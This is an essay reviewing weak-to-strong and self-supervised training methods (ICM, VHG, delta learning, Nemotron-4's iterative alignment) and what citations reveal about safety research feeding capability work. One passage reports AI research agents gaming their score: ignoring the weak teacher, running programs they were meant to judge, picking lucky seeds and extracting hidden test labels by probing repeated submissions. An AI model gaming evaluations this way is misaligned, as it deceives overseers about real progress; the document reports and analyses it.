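score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The algorithm measures mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the other labelled examples, and taking the log of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up these log probabilities. The weight α starts at 50.

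Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Avoiding contradictions requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability is highest for the labelling in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because both judgements follow from the same idea of harmlessness, which the model has already learned from its training text.

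ICM starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, to avoid getting stuck. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth.

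The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the labels and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on labels from other sources:

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chat response | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
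| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

For chat responses, one person labelled each training example, while the test used the majority view of four people. So ICM beat individual annotators at predicting a group's judgement, which is less impressive than beating careful human supervision. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time.

The pattern of errors mattered here too, since labels with the same number of random errors gave worse results than ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. Burns and colleagues had found random errors less harmful than a weak teacher's, but in their experiments the systematic errors came from another model.

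The method also worked on a larger scale. The researchers used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model gave these scores, so they don't show which assistant people would prefer.

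ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests that such methods work because they favour labels that a pretrained model can easily describe. It calls the whole process semi-supervised, because pretraining has already supplied information about the world.

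### When a model also invents the problems

A developer who lacks training problems can have one model write them and another solve them. In the simplest version, the problem-writer gets more reward when the solver fails, so it can get full reward by writing nonsensical problems. R-Zero, a 2025 method that pairs a problem-writer with a solver, treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that if the solver gets a valid problem wrong every time, no vote among its answers can produce the right label. The problem either drops out or enters the training set with a wrong answer. Consensus labelling therefore loses the problems the solver could learn most from.

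Their method, VHG, makes the problem-writer supply an answer too, and adds a verifier:

writer's reward = (1 if the verifier accepts the pair, otherwise 0) × (1 − solver's success rate)

The writer gets a reward of 0.8 for a valid problem that the solver gets right in two of ten attempts, and nothing for an invalid one. Lai and colleagues tested this on integrals, where a program can check an answer by differentiating it. The writer can differentiate x sin x + cos x to get x cos x, then ask for the integral of x cos x, without integrating anything. The share of the writer's problems with valid answers rose from 30.6% early in training to 75.5% within the first iteration.

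Both methods used a 4B Qwen3 model. These are its scores on competition integrals, where pass@8 counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct:

| Training | One attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 57.0% |
| R-Zero, first iteration | 31.9% | 58.9% |
| R-Zero, third iteration | 30.5% | 55.5% |
| VHG, first iteration | 45.4% | 66.5% |
| VHG, third iteration | 51.0% | 71.4% |

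R-Zero's small gain faded with further training, while VHG kept improving. However, the comparison favours VHG because that method started with textbook problems and example solutions from a stronger model, and the researchers did not match the total computation. Ordinary reinforcement learning that included the example data reached 42.9% on one attempt, so generating verified problems added only 2.5 points in the first iteration.

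On general mathematics, where no program can check every answer, VHG averaged 69.0%, compared with 66.2% for R-Zero at its best and 67.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The verifiers there were DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, both far stronger than the model being trained, so this result is not evidence that a small model can supervise itself.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

A higher score on one attempt doesn't show that a model can solve more problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it will solve about 97% of them at least once, a measure called pass@16. If training makes it always solve 90% of the problems and never solve the rest, its score on one attempt rises from 20% to 90% because it is more reliable, but its pass@16 falls from 97% to 90% because it can no longer solve some problems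 it used to solve occasionally.

Rahman and colleagues measured how much training on eight questions improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B when it had one attempt at each problem and when it had 16. On MATH-500, it gained 29.7 points with one attempt but only 2.6 with 16, so it could already solve most of those problems given 16 attempts. On AIME 2024, it gained more with 16 attempts (16.7 points) than with one (7.3). The researchers conclude that training did more than teach the model to solve in one attempt what it could already solve in several.

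Sixteen attempts per problem are too few to show that training has given a model a new ability. If the untrained model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Training that raises the success rate to 10% lifts that chance to 81%, but the untrained model would almost certainly solve the problem too if it had 1,000 attempts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models matched or beat their trained versions once both had enough attempts.

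A proper test would give the untrained model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each new problem that the trained model solves, with help on the answer format. Someone would also have to check the reasoning, because some attempts will reach the right answer by luck. If the untrained model still never finds a valid solution, training has probably met Li and Liu's criterion for creating an ability. Rahman and colleagues stopped at 16 attempts, and Lai and colleagues reported results for at most eight.

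Until someone runs that test, the more likely explanation for most of these gains is that the models are making better use of abilities they already had. A majority vote can't directly reward a correct answer that the model rarely gives, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that correct answers to complex problems are often in the minority. VHG is more likely to have taught the model something new, because its verifier can reward a solution that the model finds only once. But its third iteration raised the average single-attempt score on integrals by 0.8 points and left pass@8 unchanged.

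## Which published training pipelines have used these methods?

Developers of several released models have drawn on these methods, but they rarely show how much the methods contributed. They usually improve the base model, the data and the training algorithm all at once, whereas researchers running an experiment can hold everything fixed except the source of the labels. Some developers credit the research behind a technique, while others use much the same technique without crediting it. Anthropic has published a trial that failed, and for OpenAI there is only a press report.

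### NVIDIA's iterative weak-to-strong alignment

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes an open model with 340 billion parameters, credits weak-to-strong research most explicitly. It calls part of the model's post-training "iterative weak-to-strong alignment" and names the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues as the inspiration.

NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples in post-training. Models generated more than 98% of the data for SFT and preference tuning, so the company had to decide which model should write it. It started with one that was already available and replaced it once it had trained something better:

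1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote dialogues and preference data. NVIDIA chose it because it was strong for an open model and had a permissive licence.
2. NVIDIA used this data to post-train an early checkpoint of its own 340B base model, which was still in pretraining. The result, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, was better than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.
3. 340B-Interm-1-Instruct wrote a second set of data, which NVIDIA considered better than the first.
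4. NVIDIA used the second set to post-train another checkpoint of the base model, and went on generating and refining data in this way.

NVIDIA concludes that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model". It uses "weak" and "strong" to mean lower and higher scores on a set of benchmarks, regardless of model size. In the first round, the student was also much larger than its teacher. In the second, both had 340 billion parameters, which is closer to a model training a later version of itself.

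The student, the first 340B checkpoint, already outperformed Mixtral's base model before NVIDIA trained it on any of Mixtral's data. Such a student might well surpass its teacher even if it learned only how to hold a conversation. NVIDIA similarly describes the result as weak supervision eliciting strong capabilities.

That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the iterative procedure worked better than a simpler one. NVIDIA could have tested this by training the same checkpoint once on Mixtral's data and once on the second set. A third run on data from a much stronger model would have provided the ceiling needed to calculate a PGR. NVIDIA says that improving either the data or the base model while keeping the other fixed gives a better model, but it publishes no scores for either comparison.

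Not all the supervision was weak. NVIDIA built a reward model on the 340B base model, trained it on 10,000 human-annotated examples, and used it to discard poor dialogues. To decide which response in a pair was better, NVIDIA used known answers for mathematics problems and automatic checks for instructions that a program can verify, such as "answer in three paragraphs". For everything else, it first used a language model as the judge, then switched to the reward model. On a benchmark of hard comparisons, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language-model judge and 50% for guessing.

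The published scores follow the final model through the stages of its post-training, so they don't compare rounds of the iterative procedure:

| After this stage | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | 72.2 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
| SFT on general data | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
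| Three rounds of RPO | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

RPO, or reward-aware preference optimization, is NVIDIA's variant of DPO. DPO pushes the two responses in a pair apart even if one is only slightly better, while RPO aims for a gap that matches the difference between the reward model's ratings. RPO brought the largest gain after SFT, 18 points on following instructions. It depends on a reward model that combines human judgements with NVIDIA's strongest base model, so little of that gain came from the weak teacher.

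### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The evidence is better for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published scores from before and after the relevant stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) credit delta learning, in which a model learns from the difference between a better and a worse response. Scott Geng and Hamish Ivison, who helped propose the delta learning hypothesis, also worked on Olmo 3.

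The "Think" models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, write out long reasoning before they answer. They first went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, mainly with reasoning by two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues then tried more SFT, this time on responses from Qwen3 32B, and the student got worse on every benchmark. They kept those responses but paired each with one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, and used DPO to train the student to prefer the larger model's response. These are averages over ten benchmarks for a development version of the 7B model:

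| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Student before this stage | 70.3 |
| Student after SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| Student after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Ettinger and colleagues chose the method partly because too few models with openly readable reasoning were available to supply a varied pool of responses for a judge to rank. The final dataset had 200,000 prompts. They filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, because a mistake in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful.

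The gains carried over to the released models. The last row averages the 16 capability tests that Ettinger and colleagues report for each stage:

| Test | 7B student | 32B student | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 45.8 → 48.6 | 55.7 → 57.6 | 67.3 |
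| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 86.5 |
| Average of 16 tests | 61.9 → 64.1 | 70.0 → 72.1 | 75.1 |

Both students gained about two points on average, though they got slightly worse at following instructions. Later reinforcement learning more than made up that loss.

The DPO stage also still helped when reinforcement learning followed it. On the 7B model, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning gave an average score of 71.9 when run straight after SFT and 74.1 when run after SFT and DPO. DPO without reinforcement learning reached 72.7. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

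Ettinger and colleagues believe that DPO expanded what the model can do, because the trained 7B model also solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each. This rules out the simplest alternative, that DPO only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve in a few tries. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out that DPO could have strengthened abilities the model already had but very rarely used.

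The non-reasoning "Instruct" models gained far more during preference tuning. The 32B version rose from 74.4 to 86.6 on the MATH benchmark. However, its preference data combined response pairs from fixed pairs of models with response pairs ranked by a language-model judge, so the gain can't be credited to delta learning alone.

### Is a 32B source weak?

Qwen3 32B was a strong source for the 7B student, scoring almost 13 points higher in the development comparison. The 32B student was the same size as Qwen3 32B but scored lower on 14 of the 16 tests. Neither case is weak-to-strong generalization, because both students still scored below Qwen3 32B on average after the DPO stage.

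Only two of the 16 test scores come closer. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the 32B student started ahead of Qwen3 32B (33.1 against 30.7) and still rose to 37.0, though reinforcement learning later erased the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the student started behind Qwen3 32B and finished ahead.

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 32B's responses were weak in another sense, because they were worse than the data the student had already learned from. That would explain why imitating them did harm. It would also mean that a model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether imitating it will help, because SFT on a stronger model's responses did help in Geng and colleagues' experiments. A simpler possibility is that the extra SFT disturbed what the model had learned just because it used a different mix of prompts from the first round.

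Olmo 3 therefore supports the first half of the delta learning hypothesis, that a comparison can help where imitation fails, but provides little evidence for the second, that it can help even when both responses are worse than the student's own. The strength of the larger model may matter a good deal. Lee and colleagues found that when a stronger model wrote the chosen responses, the gap in reasoning quality widened on all five dimensions they measured, and they attribute gains on tasks outside the training domain to this wider gap. Repeating the Olmo 3 experiment with chosen responses from a model much weaker than the student would show how much of the gain remains.

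### Similar techniques without the credit

Earlier in 2025, Hugging Face used the same pair of Qwen models to train another open model, *SmolLM3* (2025), which has 3 billion parameters and can answer either directly or after reasoning. For the reasoning mode, Hugging Face used Qwen3-32B's responses as the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones, then trained with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO. For the direct mode, it used the existing Tülu 3 preference data.

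Hugging Face doesn't connect this choice to weak-to-strong research. It reports improvements in mathematics, science, coding, chat and other areas, but gives no separate scores for this stage. Performance on very long inputs got worse, which the developers trace to an earlier round of reasoning training. The preference data may also have contributed, since it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. The developers recovered the loss by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, at a ratio of nine to one. The model that supplied the preferred responses is more than ten times the student's size, so SmolLM3 is a case of ordinary strong supervision that also uses a weak model for contrast.

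Developers also use weak models to help choose data for released models, usually without mentioning supervision research. NVIDIA lists Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that used language models to produce training data for text-quality classifiers.

Filtering pretraining text with a model's quality ratings counts as weak supervision only if the rater is weaker than the model being trained. A developer can't use its most capable model to filter that model's own pretraining text, because the model doesn't exist yet, so the rater will often be an older, weaker one. For a small model like SmolLM3, the rater can be far more capable than the student. SmolLM3's web text came partly from FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered by a quality classifier, but SmolLM3's developers don't report how much the filtering improved the model.

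They chose the mixture of web text, code and mathematics by training models with the full 3 billion parameters on 50 to 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final 11.2 trillion. Testing at full size instead of on small models avoids the risk that the best mixture changes with model size, though the best mixture may still change with the length of training.

Olmo 3 is a clearer case of a small model choosing data for a large one. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model attempted each training problem eight times, and the team removed those it solved at least six times. They reused the rest for the 32B model. As a safeguard, the 32B model's training skipped any problem on which all its attempts earned the same reward. Ettinger and colleagues say they reused the problems because they lacked time and computing power, so the reuse did not test how well the small model chooses.

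In the same training, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning turned off scored each response to open-ended chat prompts between 0 and 1. In that mode it gets 67.9 on AlpacaEval 2, while the 32B student started reinforcement learning at 78.6, so the judge was weaker at chat than the student it graded. The student's score fell to 74.2, and then to 69.1 when the team trained it longer to make Olmo 3.1. The 7B student, which started below the judge, rose from 50.6 to 52.1.

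This would be expected if a judge pulls a better student down towards its own level, but it is far from proof. Chat made up only about a fifth of the training prompts, and some came with reference answers to help the judge. Ettinger and colleagues also found that training on precise instructions alone can lower AlpacaEval scores. Repeating the run with a stronger judge would separate these explanations.

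### Anthropic's failed transfer

The Anthropic study by Wen and colleagues includes a direct test of whether a weak-to-strong method found on small models helps in production. In the small-model experiments, nine AI agents used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the methods tuned by hand. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

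The researchers still contributed to the search by giving each agent a different general direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions, and made slower progress.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. In coding, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each program and which models were most often right. They also trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest.

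The agents used one trick to extract the hidden test labels. They could submit unlimited predictions and see the PGR for each submission. If an agent changed its answer to a single question from A to B and the PGR rose, the correct answer had to be B. The agents did this for the questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped it only when the limit was as strict as around ten for the whole search.

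The researchers chose the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit, and they removed the tricks they found. The agents still had unlimited feedback from the test set, so 0.97 is probably higher than the same method would score on fresh questions. Results on other datasets are a better guide. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding. A second idea, which relied on the student's unaided predictions, failed on coding, where those predictions were much less accurate.

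For the production trial, Wen and colleagues picked a different idea, with a PGR of 0.78. It estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, in four steps:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two responses is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak teacher is on different kinds of example, for instance when it is confident or when the strong model agrees.
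3. Combine the two sources into a probability for each label.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities, use its new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat once more.

The third step is Bayes's rule. If the teacher prefers response A,

odds that A is better = strong model's odds × (chance of this label if A is better / chance of this label if B is better)

Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, so the last factor is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If the strong model gives A only a 20% chance, its odds are 0.25 and the combined odds are 0.58, which is a 37% chance that A is better. The method now favours B. But if the strong model is nearly undecided and gives A 48%, the combined chance is 68%. The method still favours A, as the teacher did, and the student learns little beyond what the teacher's labels would have taught it.

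The second situation resembles what happened with Claude Sonnet 4, where the half-point gain was within the noise. On data about which chat responses are more helpful, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers attribute this to having the model answer with only a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first, or comparing how likely it found each full response, might have produced a stronger signal.

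Their explanation is plausible but untested, and one idea on one dataset is too little evidence to tell whether weak-to-strong methods work at production scale. Testing on small models may also make some methods look worse than they are. Wen and colleagues note that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in their search because the models were too limited, and might succeed on larger ones.

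The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* did better on a large model, Claude 4 Sonnet. But that was also a research trial, so it doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the method for a released model.

### What closed laboratories leave out

The most relevant evidence about OpenAI is secondhand. The Decoder's mid-2025 article *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarises a report by the news site The Information. According to that report, OpenAI increasingly relied on a "universal verifier", which automatically rates a model's responses even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI reportedly also used it for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

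This verifier could be a direct application of easy-to-hard supervision, but the description fits an ordinary language model with a marking guide just as well. The Decoder gives no technical details and doesn't mention weak-to-strong research. Classifying the verifier would require knowing where its training labels came from and whether it was weaker or stronger than the model it graded.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* later described a working version for mathematical proofs, which makes the idea credible. It also makes it more likely that OpenAI had something similar, but it is no evidence of how OpenAI built it. The article about OpenAI also describes more conventional training for the o1 and o3 models, which answered expert-level questions and improved by comparing their responses with human solutions. That is strong supervision when the human solutions are correct.

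Reports on closed models usually give benchmark scores and safety test results, but they seldom identify the models that wrote or graded the training data, and they almost never include the comparison runs that would isolate the effect of one technique. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, or how much, a laboratory uses weak supervision. Benchmark scores don't help, because the same score could come from better human labels, more computing power or a larger base model.

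Open reports are also a skewed sample. NVIDIA had a reason to publicise its method, since it was promoting Nemotron-4 as a tool for generating other developers' training data. Wen and colleagues observe that researchers typically publish only what worked in the end, and their own report of a half-point gain is a rare exception. So the published successes can't show how often developers tried such methods and gave up.

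## What do citations show about the influence of the safety research?

A citation shows that researchers knew about an earlier paper, but not that they would have worked differently without it. Citations are still worth reading closely because they are the main public record of how ideas moved from safety research into training pipelines.

A citation count is weak evidence of influence because it treats every citation alike. In its Nemotron-4 report, NVIDIA cites Burns and colleagues as the inspiration for part of its post-training. It also cites Meta's Llama 2 paper for the amount of text Meta used to train that model. Each citation adds one to the cited paper's count. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a safety paper. If 600 of them study safety or theory, and 20 of the other 400 took a method from it, then the safety paper supplied a capability method in only 20 of the 1,000 cases.

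Citation totals also depend on the date and on how an index handles different versions of a paper. Geng and colleagues cite the 2023 preprint of the weak-to-strong experiments, while Yuan and colleagues cite the 2024 conference version. An index that doesn't merge the two splits the paper's citations between two entries, so each count is too low. Counting by author is worse, because Collin Burns, the first author of the experiments, also helped create the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, which many papers cite only because they report a test score.

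### Grading a citation by its purpose

The sentence around a citation usually shows why the authors included it. Four purposes are worth separating:

- Source of the method: the authors say that they took an idea or procedure from the earlier work.
- Resemblance: they say that their method is similar, but not that they got it from there.
- Motivation or background: they cite the work for a problem, a definition or the state of the field.
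- Indirect link: they don't cite the work, but they cite another paper that does.

Only the first is a statement of influence. Authors can notice a resemblance after they have finished their own work, and they can take a problem from one paper and its solution from another. These are the grades for five projects, judged by how each refers to the 2023 experiments:

| Project | Wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
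| Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA | "Inspired by weak-to-strong generalization" | Source of the method |
| Superfiltering, Li and colleagues | "shares a similar spirit with our Superfiltering" | Resemblance |
| W2SR, Yuan and colleagues | strong supervision "may not hold for superhuman models" | Motivation |
| Delta learning, Geng and colleagues | paired data "may potentially enable training of superhuman models" | Background (a future use) |
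| Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues | "following the insights from Delta Learning" | Indirect link |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so one credit in five says nothing about how common such credits are.

### What NVIDIA borrowed

NVIDIA says that weak-to-strong generalization inspired its iterative procedure, but describes its preference-tuning method, RPO, only as "related to existing approaches". It seems to have chosen its words carefully, so there is good reason to believe that weak-to-strong generalization did inspire the procedure.

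It is harder to tell what NVIDIA took from the 2023 paper. NVIDIA doesn't mention the confidence loss or report a PGR. Its repeated rounds resemble the bootstrapping that Burns and colleagues tried in chess, where each student labels data for a larger one, but NVIDIA doesn't make that connection. Both projects clearly claim that a student can surpass its teacher. NVIDIA's statement that "we can elicit strong capabilities with weak supervision" repeats the 2023 paper's subtitle almost word for word, without citing the paper at that point.

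An idea like this could have persuaded the team to try a weaker teacher. They could also have been about to do so anyway and only borrowed the name, since they said they started with Mixtral for its quality and its licence.

A credit for a specific procedure is easier to check than "inspired by", because a reader can compare the two papers' procedures step by step. To find out whether test questions had leaked into Olmo 3's training data, Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model on random rewards and said they were following the protocol of *Spurious Rewards*. The scores didn't improve, which they took as a sign that there was no leak.

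Nemotron-4 has another link to safety research, which a search for "weak-to-strong" would miss. NVIDIA's training data included part of PRM800K, the collection of step-by-step mathematics labels from a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues. Burns and colleagues list that paper under scalable oversight, which is research on helping people supervise AI systems. NVIDIA mentions PRM800K only in a list of science and mathematics datasets, but this link is more certain than the inspiration because the model was trained on the data.

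### A shared vocabulary

Li and colleagues use "weak-to-strong" throughout *Superfiltering* but misdescribe the 2023 experiments, writing that they used "a weaker ChatGPT" to generate data for finetuning GPT-4. The teachers were small pretrained models related to GPT-4, and ChatGPT was involved mainly through the preference data used to train its reward models. A team that had built its method on the details of those experiments would probably not have made this mistake, so "resemblance" seems the right grade.

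W2SR has the opposite problem, because its citations understate how much it draws on earlier work. Yuan and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues in the introduction, for the point that strong supervision may run out, and again in the related work, for the definition of weak-to-strong generalization. Judging by those citations alone, a reader would conclude that the 2023 paper supplied only motivation and background. But the clearest sign of its influence is W2SR's measure of success, Reasoning Gap Recovered, which is PGR with a different ceiling. Yuan and colleagues say they "introduce" this metric, and they give no citation at that point.

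The design of Yang and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* also draws on the 2023 experiments, at least for its testing method. Yuan and colleagues cite that paper mainly to contrast it with their own work, saying that it still depends on a carefully selected, high-quality dataset.

Titles are a poor guide to influence too. Two methods from 2026, Direct-OPD and DC-W2S, both have "weak-to-strong" in their titles. Direct-OPD takes its central formula from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, while DC-W2S has a real link to this research through a theory paper in which Lang and colleagues tried to explain the 2023 results.

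### From Burns to Olmo 3

Geng and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments three times. The first citation is at the end of the introduction, where they suggest that preference pairs might one day help train superhuman models using human-quality responses. They are offering their method to safety research there, rather than saying that they took it from that research.

The other two citations are in the related work section. One supports the remark that researchers are looking for ways to supervise models that exceed human ability. The other lists the paper by Burns and colleagues with *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* as earlier work on drawing out the abilities of base models. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the paper on verifiers trained on easy problems, is not in the bibliography. Yuan and colleagues cite neither of these easy-to-hard papers.

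Geng and colleagues credit two other studies from 2024 for the idea itself. They say that they were "motivated by" these studies and call them the closest to their own. In one, Zhu and colleagues developed a method for passing on the changes that preference tuning made to a small model. In the other, Yao and colleagues trained models on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth, which improved the models on tasks such as writing biographies.

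Olmo 3, by Ettinger and colleagues, in turn credits delta learning, and here the influence is hard to doubt because four people, including Geng and Ivison, worked on both papers. But it doesn't cite Burns and colleagues.

The only route through delta learning's direct citations therefore has one strong step and one weak one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Olmo 3's developers would not have used this kind of preference data without the delta learning research, and a 10% chance that the delta learning research would not have happened without the 2023 experiments. If both conditions are needed, the chance that Olmo 3's use of the method depended on those experiments by this route is about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but with any realistic ones, the chance for the whole route can't be higher than the chance for its weaker step. There might be a stronger route through the work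 of Zhu and colleagues, if they took their idea from Burns and colleagues.

Software that follows citations automatically would find other paths that are even weaker evidence of influence. One runs from Olmo 3 through the delta learning paper by Geng and colleagues to the Nemotron-4 report, which credits the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues. But Geng and colleagues cite Nemotron-4 as an example of the usual practice of improving models with better data, including by generating many responses and keeping the best, and they wanted to show that this practice was not always necessary. The path is therefore no evidence that the weak-to-strong idea reached Olmo 3 by this route.

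### What the safety research borrowed

Safety research also drew on ordinary machine learning. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong learning as "a special type of weakly supervised learning", an older field concerned with training models on unreliable labels.

Among the common methods for noisy labels they list bootstrapping, citing Reed and colleagues (2014). (This is not the bootstrapping with intermediate models that they tried in chess.) Reed and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of the label it was given and its own current prediction:

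target = β × given label + (1 − β) × model's own prediction

One version first rounds the model's prediction to a definite answer. With β at 0.25, it gives the same kind of target as the confidence loss at its highest setting, where the student's rounded prediction gets a weight of 0.75. Burns and colleagues added the gradual increase in that weight and the adjustment that makes half of each batch count as "yes", and they applied the method to a much larger pretrained model. They call their loss "similar to past work", citing the 2004 paper on entropy minimization. This counts only as a resemblance by the grades used above, although the older work had already supplied most of the formula.

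Students had also outperformed their teachers in earlier work. Furlanello and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same design as their teacher, and the students often did better. Xie and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier, used it to label many unlabelled images, and trained a student of equal or larger size on both the original and the new labels. They then made the student the next teacher and repeated the process. NVIDIA's rounds of data generation follow much the same pattern.

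Burns and colleagues give several differences between this work and their own:

- Much research on noisy labels assumes that errors are spread evenly. A weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to correct.
- In most earlier student-teacher work, the student was not much more capable than its teacher.
- Furlanello and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did use students at least as capable as their teachers. But those students started from random weights and also had access to correct labels.
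- The 2023 experiments aimed at much larger leaps, which Burns and colleagues compare to a third-grade supervisor teaching a twelfth-grade student.

These differences matter a great deal for the safety question, because a student that sees correct labels can't show what would happen when no one can provide them. The differences matter less to a developer who has some correct labels and just wants a better model. Such a developer could have cited Xie and colleagues for the idea that a student can surpass its teacher, but might cite Burns and colleagues instead because their paper is newer and deals with language models. So even when a team sincerely credits the 2023 paper, the citation shows only where the team found the idea, which may be older.

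### Where the record misleads

Some citations exaggerate a paper's influence. Once a paper has named a subject, later authors will cite it out of courtesy or because they expect reviewers to ask for it. A citation in a sentence that only defines weak-to-strong generalization is therefore weak evidence of influence, because almost any paper on the subject needs such a sentence in its related-work section.

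Missing citations can also hide influence. Authors may borrow a measure without crediting it, as with Reasoning Gap Recovered, or use a technique so familiar that no one remembers its source. Hugging Face built preference pairs for SmolLM3 from a strong and a weak Qwen model without linking the method to weak-to-strong research. It may have drawn on that research without citing it or chosen the method independently, and the missing citation doesn't show which.

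Closed laboratories leave a larger gap in the citation record. If ten companies use a method, two describe it in public and one of those cites its source, citations show one case out of ten. The gap matters especially for OpenAI, where the 2023 experiments took place. The team used the company's own ChatGPT preference data, so the safety research had at least some contact with the product. Colleagues could have learned the results in a meeting, which would leave no citation.

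People also carry ideas from one project to another. Teng Xiao, a co-author of W2SR, is listed among Olmo 3's core contributors. So at least one member of that team knew the weak-to-strong literature well, even though Olmo 3's bibliography doesn't include the best-known paper in that literature. This doesn't show that the knowledge affected Olmo 3, but it does show that a missing citation is weak evidence that a team didn't know a paper.

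Safety terms in a paper don't reliably indicate its purpose. NVIDIA uses "alignment" for nearly all post-training, including training to write better code. Yuan and colleagues end by hoping for "scalable oversight that enables strong reasoning capabilities to be widely attainable". They mean a cheaper way to make models reason better, whereas Burns and colleagues use "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise models. Sorting papers by keyword would count both the NVIDIA and Yuan papers as safety research, and miss two of the clearest cases of safety research being reused to improve capability.

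### What a better study would need

A fair estimate needs two samples. The first would be a random sample of papers that cite Burns and colleagues or *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. It would show how often a citation credits a method, but it would miss teams that used a method without citing its source. The second would be a sample of capability work, such as all technical reports on models released in a given year, checked for these methods whether or not the reports cite a source.

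The first sample would not have to be large. For a margin of error of m at the usual 95% confidence, the number of papers required is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the share that credit a method. If that share is about 10% and a margin of five percentage points is enough, 139 papers will do. Estimating the share separately for safety and capability papers would take about that many of each.

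Readers would then give each paper two grades, one for what its citing sentences say and one for how much its method shares with the earlier work: a teacher weaker than the student, the same loss, and the same measure of success. W2SR would get a low grade for its citing sentences and a high one for its method. Papers with such a mismatch need the closest reading.

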